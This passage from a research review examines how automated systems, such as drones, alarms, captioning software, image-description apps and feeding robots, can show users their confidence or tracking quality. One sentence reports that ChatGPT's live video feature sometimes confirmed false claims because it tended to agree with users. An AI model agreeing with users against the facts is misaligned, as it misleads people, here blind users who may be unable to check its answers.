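All four groups with cues inspected significantly more checkpoints themselves once the storm began, while the change in the gauge-only group could be due to chance. But during the storm, only the group with the written cue inspected clearly more checkpoints themselves than the gauge-only group. The written cue was also the only one that clearly improved *sensitivity*, a measure of how well people and drone together told damaged road from sound road (0.92 against 0.38). The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

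Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written cue worked best because it referred to the person's choice, while the others signalled only that something was wrong. Participants also had to hear the tone over the thunder and the drone.

The gauge may still have had some effect, but every group had one, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without it. Some people may also have kept using the drone to save time. They had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints, and the researchers estimated that inspecting them all manually would take about 550. Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, though, because people with the written cue had the same limit and still switched.

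McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, by contrast, benefited from a continuously updated display, perhaps because they used it for longer. The drone's users had only a few minutes to learn what a falling gauge meant for their results. A constant display may need more practice than a cue that appears right after a poor choice.

### Choosing when to show confidence

In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) tried to predict people's poor choices, whereas the drone's software acted only after people had made them. Participants transcribed 60 distorted images of letters and digits, choosing for each whether to type the characters themselves or leave it to an AI. The AI was right about half the time, and much more often on some styles of image than on others.

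The researchers first collected choices from 151 people, who saw the AI's confidence on a random selection of images. They used these choices to train a neural network that predicts whether a person will give the next image to the AI, and it was right about 82% of the time. For each new image, the method then works as follows:

1. Predict the chance that the person will choose the AI if they see its confidence (r₁) and if they don't (r₀).
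2. Estimate the AI's chance of success (p).
3. Calculate how much closer to p the confidence figure would bring the person's reliance: |r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p|.
4. Show the figure if this gain is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer figures.

In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The network predicted that the person would choose the AI 35% of the time without seeing this figure and 66% of the time with it. Showing the figure would therefore shrink the gap between the AI's chance of success and the person's chance of choosing it from 50 percentage points to about 20. The system showed the figure, and the person chose the AI, which was right.

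Among the 52 people who tested the method, choices matched the AI's successes about equally well whether the system showed many figures or few. When earlier participants saw figures at random, their choices got worse as the figures became rarer. This suggests that showing figures only at well-chosen times can replace a constant display. However, the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

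The method's target, that people use the AI as often as it succeeds, is also questionable. If an AI succeeds 85% of the time and the person would succeed 60% of the time, the person should use the AI every time, not 85% of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that leaving out the person's ability is an important limitation. Their participants were right on 84% of the images they typed themselves, so the AI often had to be very reliable to be the better choice.

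Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested two image classifiers that could ask people for help. Both were right 80% of the time. One used its ordinary output score as its confidence, while the other had an additional network trained to predict whether its answer was correct. In two rounds with eight people each, trust was about 40% higher and team performance about 5% better with the second classifier. Both classifiers requested help selectively, so the comparison shows the value of a better confidence signal but does not isolate the effect of adaptive timing.

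In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by five points each time the person ignored a request and rose by five each time the person stepped in unasked. Lowering the threshold makes sense if people ignore requests because they can see that the classifier is right. But an eater might ignore a robot's warnings because they are tired, and would then get fewer warnings as the meal went on.

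A cue can also come early enough to let people prepare. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025), 60 people went through simulated takeovers online, with and without an alert before the takeover request. People felt better prepared with the alert and rated its notice time higher, but it made switching from another task only modestly easier. These ratings don't show that people would have taken over more safely.

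### What an adaptive cue requires

The right time for an adaptive cue depends on how reliable the system is and how good the person's alternative is. Okamura and Yamada knew both because they controlled the drone's reliability and had designed photographs that people could usually judge correctly. A feeding robot would have to estimate both during a meal.

If the camera tracks a grandchild's face instead of the user's with high confidence, an adaptive cue fails just as a lamp would, because the robot's estimate of its own reliability stays high.

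To give the right cue, the robot has to estimate the person's alternative. The same cue could be right with a carer in the room and wrong after the carer has left. With a lamp, the robot has to estimate only how well it is tracking the eater, who knows whether the carer is there and can judge the alternative.

People may also prefer a less reliable option for good reasons. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, that is below 1 for someone who would rather not do the task manually. Suppose a carer succeeds with 98% of bites and the robot with 85%. The basic rule would treat using the robot as over-trust. For an eater who values eating without help, γ might be 0.8. This lowers the carer's figure to 78%, below the robot's 85%, so the robot gives no cue. But someone has to choose γ, and the eater's preference may differ between breakfast alone and dinner with guests.

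Waiting for evidence of overreliance is also riskier with a feeding robot than in the drone task. Under the drone task's rule, the person eating would have accepted two risky bites before the first cue. Predicting reliance could allow an earlier cue, but Fukuchi and Yamada needed about 9,000 choices from 151 people to train their network. Collecting that much data from people who eat with a robot's help would be difficult, and their reasons for accepting a bite may vary more.

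### Graded alarms and false alarms

A simpler warning comes on whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, whatever the person is doing. Designers often set that level cautiously so that the alarm misses few dangers, but this also causes many false alarms. People then respond to alarms more slowly or begin to ignore them, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. A graded alarm, or *likelihood alarm*, distinguishes probable dangers from possible ones.

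In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with two, three and four states. Forty-four students did arithmetic while monitoring containers in a simulated chemical plant. Thirty percent of the containers were faulty, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one, with no way to check it. The three alarms were equally good at detecting faults, and each gave some kind of alert for 68 of 100 containers. After a practice round, the researchers told the students how often each signal was right.

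| Alarm | Signal | Number of alerts | Share that were right | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

In all three alarms, a green light meant that the system had found no fault. Students made the most wrong decisions with the two-state alarm and the fewest with the four-state alarm. The graded alarms led to fewer needless repairs but did not significantly reduce the number of faulty containers that students missed.

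Ignoring alarms was sensible in this experiment. Students lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so a repair was worthwhile only if the alert was right more than half the time. With the two-state alarm, they would have lost fewer points by ignoring every alert.

A feeding robot's failures are more serious than its false alarms. With a carer present, the eater in the earlier example should heed any warning that means more than a 10% chance of a bad bite. That includes a yellow light that is right 18% of the time, yet the students ignored almost every such light. The wording or colour of a mild warning therefore has to reflect how serious a failure would be as well as how likely it is.

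Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students treated the four-state alarm's yellow light much like green, so they may have used it as a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold. If so, the extra states were not the reason for its success, and a two-state alarm that came on less often would have worked as well.

The best number of steps may also depend on how accurate the system is. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* analysed results from 18 people who searched images of baggage with an AI's help. With a simple "danger" or "safe" signal, threat detection improved as the AI's reliability rose from 70% to 90%. With four graded signals, detection was better at 80% reliability than at 70%, but got worse at 90%, perhaps because the intermediate signals made people reconsider advice that was nearly always right. Only six people worked at each level of reliability, so this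 pattern needs testing with more people.

### Vibration that conveys uncertainty

When a system is unsure, a designer can make its main signal less specific instead of adding a separate confidence signal. Driessen (2019), in *Feeling Uncertain*, tested this approach with 14 people who wore a belt of 16 small vibrating motors while driving a simulated car through thick fog. When another vehicle was getting close, the belt vibrated on the side facing it, and more strongly as the time to collision fell.

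In some drives, the car's sensors could identify another vehicle's lane only within 33 metres, about as far as the driver could see. One version of the belt did not vibrate until the sensors identified the lane. Another vibrated earlier, sweeping back and forth across the possible directions. In a third condition, the sensors worked perfectly and the belt gave a precise direction from the start.

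When drivers came up behind slower vehicles, their minimum time to collision averaged 1.2 seconds with confident signals only, 2.6 seconds when uncertain signals were added and 3.9 seconds with early, precise signals. Withholding uncertain information was therefore the worst option, but better sensing helped more than any way of conveying uncertainty.

Much of the benefit probably came from the earlier warning. At the speeds in the experiment, a vehicle 33 metres ahead was about 3 seconds from a collision, while the uncertain signal could begin 9 seconds before one. An early vibration with no direction might have worked nearly as well, but the experiment did not include one.

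Drivers found the uncertain signals useful in fog but gave them neutral ratings in rain, when they could see the other vehicles themselves. Driessen warns that if the belt vibrated only when the driver couldn't see well, the driver couldn't tell whether a lack of vibration meant that the road was clear or that the system had withheld a signal as unnecessary. Any adaptive cue has the same problem. A faint constant light showing that the system is working would help, though it wouldn't reveal when the system was confident but wrong.

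### Colours, numbers and bars

Before their work on the heartbeat display, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues compared visual formats in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (2018). They showed 46 people pictures of a road with coloured overlays that varied in one of 11 ways, such as colour, size, blur or flashing speed. For each of the 11, people sorted three versions by urgency. They sorted changes of colour, from blue through purple to red, most consistently. Colour was also the most popular format, with average ratings of about 80 out of 100. No other format averaged above 70.

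Mapmakers can use blur to show that information is uncertain, so a sharper image suggests more certainty. But people who sorted the road pictures tended to see sharper overlays as more urgent. A feeding robot's lamp could be misread in a similar way if its designer intends a bright light to mean good tracking and the person eating takes it as a warning.

The study measured whether people could order side-by-side pictures, not whether they relied on a car appropriately. Drivers would see only one colour at a time. Colours can also mean different things in different cultures, and some people have trouble telling red from green. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which graphics conveyed uncertainty as well as words or numbers did, so there is no general reason to prefer a percentage to a bar.

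### Robots that hesitate

A robot arm can also show low confidence by moving hesitantly. Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, first asked 60 people online to watch videos of an arm and judge whether its confidence was low, high or 100%. Each person saw one of six formats. People were right 79% of the time with a grid of 100 small icons, 77% with a bar, 71% with a gauge and 67% when the arm paused and moved more slowly. Only about ten people saw each format, so these differences are uncertain. The icons had a clearer advantage when the arm's confidence was 98%. Eight in ten people classified that level correctly with the icons, compared with three in ten with the gauge and two in ten with the bar.

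In the main experiment, 36 people worked beside a real robot arm that packed boxes of pills, some of them supposedly defective. For half of them, a phone on the arm showed the icons. For the rest, when confidence was low, the arm hovered over a box for up to 6 seconds and took up to 10 seconds to move it. People then decided whether to ship each package or send it for more testing.

Both groups shipped far fewer packages at low confidence. But people who saw the arm hesitate shipped 7.0 of every 10 packages on average, compared with 4.7 for those who saw the icons. People with the icons often described a cut-off, such as 95%, while the others tended to describe the robot as either confident or not. Some people with the icons became suspicious when the display showed 100% for every box. The researchers had made up the confidence values, so there were no real outcomes to show which group relied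 on the robot more appropriately.

Hesitation could suit a feeding robot because the eater is probably already watching the fork and would have more time to refuse a bite. But it slows the meal, and the robot might also pause for other reasons, such as waiting for the eater to finish chewing. The eater may also need to tell 85% from 95%, and both would look like a brief pause.

### Marking where sensing stops

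*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) tested markers that show what a robot can see. People often assume that a robot's field of view is as wide as their own, which is more than 180 degrees, but the humanoid robot in this study had a field of view of about 54 degrees. Forty-one people wearing augmented-reality headsets assembled a model aeroplane and guessed whether the robot could see each tool they needed.

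| Marker | Correct guesses | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% | 11.4 s |

People were about equally confident in all five conditions, so those with no marker did not realise how often they were wrong. Some who saw the semi-transparent panels took them for beams of vision and thought the robot could see only what was inside them, which is the opposite of the mistake the designers wanted to prevent. Everyone saw one of the two table markers last, so practice may have helped with those, although participants did not find out whether their guesses were right.

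These markers show a fixed limit, whereas a tracking indicator shows how well the system is tracking the user within that limit. Designers can work out the edge of a camera's view from its lens and position, without a confidence estimate from the software. For a feeding robot, a mark on each side of the headrest could show where the eater's head needs to be. The eater could learn the marks once and not have to keep checking them.

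But a mouth can be between the marks and still be hard to track because of glare, a hand or a second face. Someone who takes the marks as a sign of good tracking would rely too much on the robot in these conditions. Marks are most useful when most tracking failures happen because the person has moved out of view. They could also be combined with a lamp, since an eater who is between the marks and sees the lamp dim would know that their position isn't the cause.

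### Limited attention or one usable sense

The drone experiment supports giving someone busy with another task a brief cue about what to reconsider, rather than a gauge alone. The three-step bar described earlier adds some support, since drivers took control significantly sooner only when it came with a chime. Someone eating could have a constant lamp to check occasionally and a short signal when tracking gets worse. The signal would have to be accurate enough to justify interrupting a conversation, because a repeated chime is harder to ignore than a flickering lamp.

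People who can use only one sense are less able to take in an additional signal. Driessen's belt is a useful model for them because the same vibration conveyed both direction and uncertainty. Sound guidance for a blind person could similarly become less specific when the system is unsure. But users may mistake this vagueness for a fault. One driver could never tell whether the belt was conveying uncertainty or just behaving unclearly.

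None of these experiments shows whether sight, sound or touch works best. The drone's written cue referred to the person's choice but its tone did not, so the difference in their effects may be due to meaning as much as to the sense involved. The best channel also depends on the person and the situation. A light can distract a deaf eater from sign language, a tone can make it harder for a blind person to hear other sounds, and vibration is useless on skin that has lost sensation.

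## Studies of blind and deaf users

Blind people using an app that describes photographs and deaf people reading automatic captions of a conversation often cannot check the output themselves, whereas a driver who doubts a display can look at the road. If the app reads "6 mg" on a medicine bottle as "8 mg", the wrong description sounds as fluent as a correct one. An indicator may be the only evidence of failure, so an accurate one is more useful to these users than to a driver, and a misleading one can do more harm.

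Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, note that blind people can still check a description by retaking the photo, comparing several apps, using their other senses or asking someone who can see. Context also helps, since an accordion reported in a kitchen is probably a mistake. But these checks take time, and context exposes only implausible errors. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people identified only about half of the errors that object-detection software made.

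### What a PeopleLens wearer hears

The PeopleLens is a research headset that Microsoft developed to help blind children find and talk to the people around them. It locates and identifies people with a camera and plays sounds that seem to come from each person's direction. (It also signals to the people nearby, who are bystanders and come up later.) Microsoft's *PeopleLens*, a description of the device, lists these sounds:

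- *Bump.* A percussive bump plays when the wearer's gaze crosses a person up to 10 metres away.
- *Name.* The person's name follows if they have registered with the system, are within 4 metres, and the software can detect both their ears.
- *Woodblocks.* If the system has seen someone for a second without identifying them, woodblock sounds guide the wearer towards the face. The pitch changes to help the wearer adjust their gaze.
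- *Click.* A click acknowledges someone who hasn't registered.

Suppose a classmate called Maya is sitting three metres away. The wearer turns towards her and hears a bump but no name, because the camera is pointing at Maya's knees. The woodblock sounds start, and their pitch changes as the wearer raises their head. Once the software can identify the face, the wearer hears "Maya".

Together, the sounds track the system's progress in sensing someone. The bump and the name mark separate stages, while the woodblocks give continuous feedback. Their pitch depends on where the face is, not on a confidence score, but because centring the face helps the system identify it, the pitch also indicates how good the conditions for sensing are.

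The wearer can also learn from the woodblocks how to improve the sensing, but the eater cannot learn this from the lamp on the feeding robot. The lamp dims in the same way for low sun, a slumped posture or a hand in front of the mouth, so the eater has to work out the cause.

The name, by contrast, is an output of the system, and in Microsoft's description, nothing in the sound conveys how sure the system is of it. If the software mistook Maya for her sister, the wearer would hear the wrong name as clearly as the right one, even with the face perfectly centred. Confidence in tracking a person can therefore differ from confidence in an output about that person, so an indicator of one does not indicate the other.

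Some tracking errors also produce no warning. Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling meaningful use of AI-infused educational technologies for children with blindness*, describe how an earlier version of the headset tracked people. Its distance estimates were unreliable, so it matched new sightings to known people mainly by direction. Because the wearer's head moves so much, it also kept each person in its records for 10 seconds after last seeing them. This could leave what the team calls "ghosts" of people who had already gone. A sound that faded as time passed since the last sighting would reveal a ghost.

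The team dealt with these limits by designing games in which the other players mostly stay still and in front of the wearer, with no more than eight people in all. Restricting a device to conditions in which it senses well is an alternative to an indicator, and it takes none of the user's attention. But this approach can't help a child who wants to find a friend in a crowded playground.

### What the studies with children measured

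For *Social Sensemaking with AI*, Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) worked for seven months with one blind 12-year-old, his family and his school to study how to design for an AI whose abilities are uncertain. They describe how his use of the headset differed from what they had imagined. The study of the games, a pilot with teachers and children in three locations, examined what makes a good curriculum and what the participants counted as success. *Put Your Hands Up* followed five children with differing levels of sight as they tried out an AI headset in a classroom. It examined how they began *joint attention*, in which two people attend to the same thing and know that they are doing so.

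None of the three was designed to test whether the tracking sounds led children to rely on the headset at the right moments. The researchers had reasons for choosing other aims. Few children are born blind, and Morrison and colleagues point out in the paper on the games that badly chosen measures can exclude users' own views of what is valuable.

Reliance could still be measured without clinical tests. An observer could count how often a child greets the right person after hearing a name, speaks to someone who has left, or waits for a name when a familiar voice would have been enough. A controlled comparison is also practical, because the headset's app can load different sets of sounds for different activities. The same few children could play some games with the guiding sounds and some without, in random order. This experiment would nearly answer whether tracking indicators improve reliance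 on one kind of device.

*I don't really get involved in that way*, based partly on interviews with ten blind adults, reports that they experience missing feedback about other people's attention as voids that block them from taking part, especially in groups. This suggests a need for information about people, but it doesn't show that users also want to hear how well a machine is sensing those people. Such feedback would have to be useful enough to justify the extra sound, which competes with the voices a blind child is trying to follow.

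### A bad photo or a bad judgement

Apps that describe photographs have many more users than the PeopleLens, and people seem to trust them more than they used to. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For two weeks, participants photographed whatever they wanted described, could ask follow-up questions, and rated each exchange. They produced 553 diary entries, and the researchers have analysed 60 of them, ten from each of six people.

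Trust in those entries averaged 3.75 out of 5 and satisfaction 4.15 out of 5. In the team's earlier diary study, when such apps used older models, trust averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale and satisfaction 2.76 out of 5. In the newer study, some participants used the app to identify medication and get advice about doses.

The higher trust may be deserved, since the models had improved. But a diary can't show this if the user is the only judge of the descriptions. Someone who doesn't notice that a description is wrong will rate it as highly as a correct one, so unnoticed errors, which are the most dangerous, would raise the average rating.

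When users do notice an error, they may blame themselves. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six blind people about AI tools. The interviewees adjusted their trust to the stakes. One would double-check a description of medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. But when errors occurred in low-stakes tasks, participants often blamed their own aim, distance or lighting and assumed the model was working properly.

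They may often have been right about the cause. In Garg and colleagues' study of product photos, the best model wrongly described about 2% of clear photos and 25% of flawed ones. At those rates, a user who took 100 of each would get 27 wrong descriptions, and better photos would prevent about 23 of them.

Self-blame is still a problem. A sighted helper who received a blurred photo would ask for another, but the app may describe it without warning that the description could be wrong. Users who blame the camera for every error also don't learn about the model's weaknesses. They might retake a clear photo several times, get the same wrong answer each time, and become more convinced of it. One interviewee took three or four pictures from different angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same. Different angles help with glare and framing, but not when the model consistently misidentifies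 the object.

Sakib and colleagues recommend that apps signal problems with the input separately from errors by the model. A single confidence figure can't do this, because a blurred photo and an unfamiliar object could both lower it by the same amount. Two signals would support different actions:

| Photo | Model | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Sure or unsure | Take another photo |
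| Good | Unsure | Scan the barcode or ask a person |
| Good | Sure | Rely on it, unless an error would be serious |

The proposal is plausible but untested. The woodblocks are a working example of the first signal and show that it can be specific enough for users to act on. An input signal may also be easier to make accurate than a confidence score, since software can measure blur or the position of a face without having to determine whether its answer is correct.

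Feedback on photo quality could backfire in two ways. People might take "good photo" to mean that the description is good too. And repeated messages about poor photos could make someone whose hands shake blame themselves more, unless the wording makes clear that the limitation is the system's.

Newer assistants can give such guidance in conversation. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed eight blind and low-vision people using ChatGPT's live video feature, which OpenAI released in late 2024. When one participant wanted a label read, ChatGPT suggested tilting the object away from the light, confirmed that the glare had gone and read the label. In other cases, it confirmed things that were false because it tended to agree with users. Confirming that the camera has a good view is useful only if the system also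 reports when the view is bad.

### Disagreement as a warning

Chen and colleagues tested disagreement between AI models as a signal of uncertainty, which requires no confidence score. If models describe the same photograph differently, at least some of the descriptions must be wrong or incomplete. The researchers had three models describe each image three times and presented the results to 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI image description tools.

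Each participant judged descriptions of nine images, with three images in each of three formats. The first format was a single description, and the second was a list of all nine descriptions of the image. The third combined the nine into one text that kept the variations, such as a table top of "marble or glass or wood", and added a summary of where the models' descriptions matched and differed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable.

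| | One description | List of nine | Combined text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flagged claims that were wrong or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Flagged claims that were sound | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged almost five times as many claims with the combined format as with a single description. Yet the share of mistaken flags fell from 22% to 13%, excluding flags that were for opinions or were irrelevant.

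The increase overstates how much better people became at finding errors. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find. If a single description correctly calls the table marble, there is nothing to flag, but the combined text also calls it glass and wood. A fairer measure would compare the share of errors people catch in the same description with and without the variations.

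Participants relied on better evidence of error when they had several descriptions to compare. With one description, they most often doubted a claim because it lacked detail, which is weak evidence of error. Confident wording could also mislead them. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no hedges, although it was among those with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, about 95% of participants' flags were for inconsistencies between them.

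Inconsistency between models can also mislead users. One participant flagged a correct claim about a country on a map because only some of the models had mentioned the country. Misleading agreement is more serious, because models with the same weakness will agree on a wrong answer, and users may feel sure of it.

The fall in perceived reliability is also hard to interpret as better calibration. The researchers chose images that were ambiguous or difficult for AI, so greater doubt was probably justified. Without easy images for comparison, the experiment can't show whether trust would have stayed high where the models were reliable. The researchers also asked people to look for errors, and didn't record what they would have done with the information, such as taking a pill or calling someone.

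Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Most found the list of nine too much, because a screen reader presents text in sequence and they had to remember each version. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with live video, where there may be no time to read out alternatives, and suggest marking doubtful claims with a change of pitch or a softer voice.

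The principle could apply to tracking. A feeding robot could run two trackers and dim its lamp when they disagree about where the mouth is. This would catch errors that only one tracker makes, but it would miss the error if both followed the grandchild instead of the user.

### Doubtful words in captions

Speech-recognition software gives each word a confidence score, which captions normally don't show. Designers could mark low-scoring words, so that a deaf reader would know that "flour" might have been "flower". Researchers have tested this more directly than any other confidence display for disabled users, and the results differ for preference, distraction and comprehension.

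#### Preferences

*Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017) reports a study in which 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched videos simulating a one-to-one business meeting. The captions had a word error rate of about 23%. Some were unmarked, and others showed uncertain words italicized, underlined, or in bold yellow. Participants were initially interested in the markings, but after trying them, 86% ranked the unmarked captions first. All three kinds of marking scored significantly lower.

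Shiver and Wolfe (2015), in *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia*, found a similar gap between wanting an indicator and finding it helpful. Of 95 deaf participants who watched news videos, 68 disagreed that colour-coding uncertain words had helped them understand, but 73 said they would want such a feature. Asking people whether they would like an indicator is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will help them.

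In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), deaf and hard-of-hearing students helped to design captions for augmented-reality glasses. They suggested emoticons for uncertain words and preferred red squiggly lines to plain underlining because they knew the squiggly lines from word processors. Familiarity might well help, since some of Berke's participants disliked the marking because it didn't look like television captions. But these are preferences about a design, and Berke's participants also liked the idea of marking until they used it, which is a reason for caution about newer designs.

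#### Distraction

Distraction was the most common complaint in Berke's study. Participants were already dividing their attention between the captions and the speaker, and the changes in the text made both harder to follow. They also thought marked captions were less accurate than unmarked ones, although the error rates were the same. Their lower opinion of the marked captions may be the more accurate one, since nearly a quarter of the words were wrong.

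Deaf and hard-of-hearing users don't seem to object to all marking in captions. When Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth tried underlining *important* words, these users favoured underlining 5% to 15% of the text. Marking every error in Berke's captions could have meant marking more of the text than that. Marks for importance also direct readers to useful words, whereas marks for doubt give them reason to distrust a word without supplying the right one.

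#### Comprehension

Shiver and Wolfe tested comprehension by asking questions after each video. Automatic captions clearly helped compared with no captions, but colour-coding the uncertain words made no measurable difference. Perfect captions written by people weren't significantly better than the automatic ones either, even though the automatic ones had error rates of 12% to 20%. If correcting every error didn't measurably raise scores, marking the errors was unlikely to. The researchers suspect that participants were tired by the end of a long session. Whatever the reason, the test was too insensitive to rule out a benefit from colour-coding.

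Berke's team ran a pilot that tested the comprehension of 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing students with 12 styles of marking, and found no significant effect (described in Berke, Kafle and colleagues, 2017, *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings*). The wider evidence reviewed in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) is mixed. In one study, highlighting words that were probably correct improved readers' comprehension, but other work found no significant benefit from coloured text.

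Participants in these experiments also could not ask the speaker to repeat a marked word, which is the most useful response to a mark, because they were watching recorded videos. *Social, Environmental, and Technical Factors at Play in the Current Use* (2021) observes that research on conveying caption uncertainty has mostly used simulated conversations like these. Because participants had a signal but no usable alternative to the captions, theory predicts little benefit even from accurate marks.

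Marking doubt works better when people can check the words. Nowrin and Vertanen, in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, studied software that reads a transcription aloud so that the listener can catch mistakes. Listeners were 12% better, in relative terms, at detecting errors when the audio slowed down only where the recogniser's confidence was low than when all of it was slow, and they took 11% less time to listen and decide. Someone who has dictated a message knows which words it should contain, so they can check a passage when it slows down. As with Driessen's belt, the signal needs no extra channel.

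#### Better captions, worse marks

Speech recognition has improved since Berke's study. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, surveyed 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, who rated automatic captions about as highly as the captions broadcast on live television. Fewer errors might make marking less intrusive but can also make it less informative.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the software marks 70% of wrong words and mistakenly marks 10% of right ones. If 20 words in 100 are wrong, it marks 14 wrong words and 8 right ones, so 64% of the marks are correct. If only 5 words in 100 are wrong, it marks an average of 3.5 wrong words and 9.5 right ones, so only 27% of the marks are correct. Confidence scores have to improve as recognition does, or readers will learn to ignore the marks. The same applies to a feeding robot that gets so good at finding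 mouths that most of its warnings are false.

### When the person being sensed sees the signal

Captioning software transcribes the speaker's words, but the reader relies on the result. Marking uncertain words where the speaker can see them might therefore improve the transcription. Seita, Albusays and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Changes in Speakers who are Automatically Captioned in Meetings*, had 12 hearing and 9 deaf or hard-of-hearing people hold small-group discussions without captioning software, with it, and with a version that italicised and underlined uncertain words for everyone to see.

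Hearing people spoke more loudly with captions, marked or unmarked, than without them. Their voices were also clearer with marked captions than with none. Yet the marked captions had as many errors as the unmarked ones, perhaps because a mark shows that a word went wrong but not what to change. Speakers also talked faster with marked captions than with none, which may have offset some of the benefit of speaking clearly.

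*Notification Designs for Influencing Hearing Speakers' Behaviors During Captioned Conversations* (Seita, Andrew and Huenerfauth, 2025) tested notifications prompting hearing people in video calls to speak more slowly, loudly or clearly. These more specific prompts are closer to the woodblocks because they show the person how to help. The researchers simulated the automatic system, so they tested how to present such prompts, not whether software could choose the right one.

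The caption results apply only partly to tracking because the signals come at different times. A doubtful word appears on the screen after the sensing is over, when the only remedy is to repeat it. A tracking lamp dims before the system acts, so an eater who sees it may still be able to sit up, wait or close their mouth. The lack of a measured benefit from marking captions is therefore weak evidence against a lamp. The complaints about distraction apply more directly, because an eater talking with family has to divide their attention much as a deaf person in a meeting does.

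## Studies of robots and devices that act on the user's body

Robots that feed, dress, guide or lift people touch or move the same person they sense, so tracking errors affect the user's body directly. A feeding robot that mislocates the user's mouth may hit their cheek with the fork, whereas a deaf reader who doubts a caption can ask the speaker to repeat it. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use such robots with or without a live tracking indicator.

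Researchers have run randomised experiments with robots that touch people. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people aged 68 to 88 walked beside a robot without contact, holding its wrist, linking arms with it, and resting a forearm on its arm, in random order. Participants reported more safety, trust and comfort when they held the wrist or rested a forearm. The experiment did not test the effect of showing people how well the robot was sensing them. An experimenter steered the robot by remote control, so participants never had to judge whether it was tracking them well enough for them to follow it.

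A direct trial would be hard to run in one person's home because poor tracking may be rare. Suppose someone eats ten meals of 20 bites with a feeding robot that tracks them poorly on one bite in ten, and the robot shows how well it is tracking them during five randomly chosen meals. That gives about ten poorly tracked bites with the indicator and ten without. Even if the person refused eight of the ten with the indicator and only four of the ten without it, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Researchers would need many more meals, or would have to make tracking harder on purpose, for example by putting a bright light behind the eater.

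### What feeding robots show their users

Several feeding robots already show users something about how the robot senses them. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-armed robot that puts food inside the user's mouth. Its screen shows live video marked with the direction of the user's face and whether the mouth is open. While the robot moves, the whole screen becomes a stop button.

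The marked picture shows what the software has detected but not the confidence of each detection. It could also mislead users about where the spoon will go. After the first successful bite, the robot saves time by reusing the stored mouth position unless the user presses a button to estimate it again. Someone who has slumped since then might see their face correctly marked on the screen while the robot aims at the old position. To be useful on this robot, a tracking indicator would have to show how well the stored position matches the current one.

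The robot also has a monitor that stops the arm if sounds, forces or movements seem abnormal. In their study of eight people with motor impairments, Park and colleagues made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms, because an experimenter was always ready to stop the robot. The results therefore don't show how people eating alone, who would need a more sensitive monitor, would cope with its alarms.

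Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, tested a robot arm that people control through an app on their own phone, tablet or laptop. The team designed it with two community researchers, men with quadriplegia who helped plan the work and co-authored the paper. One of them helped list what might go wrong during a meal, including the robot failing to perceive the user's face and stopping too far from it.

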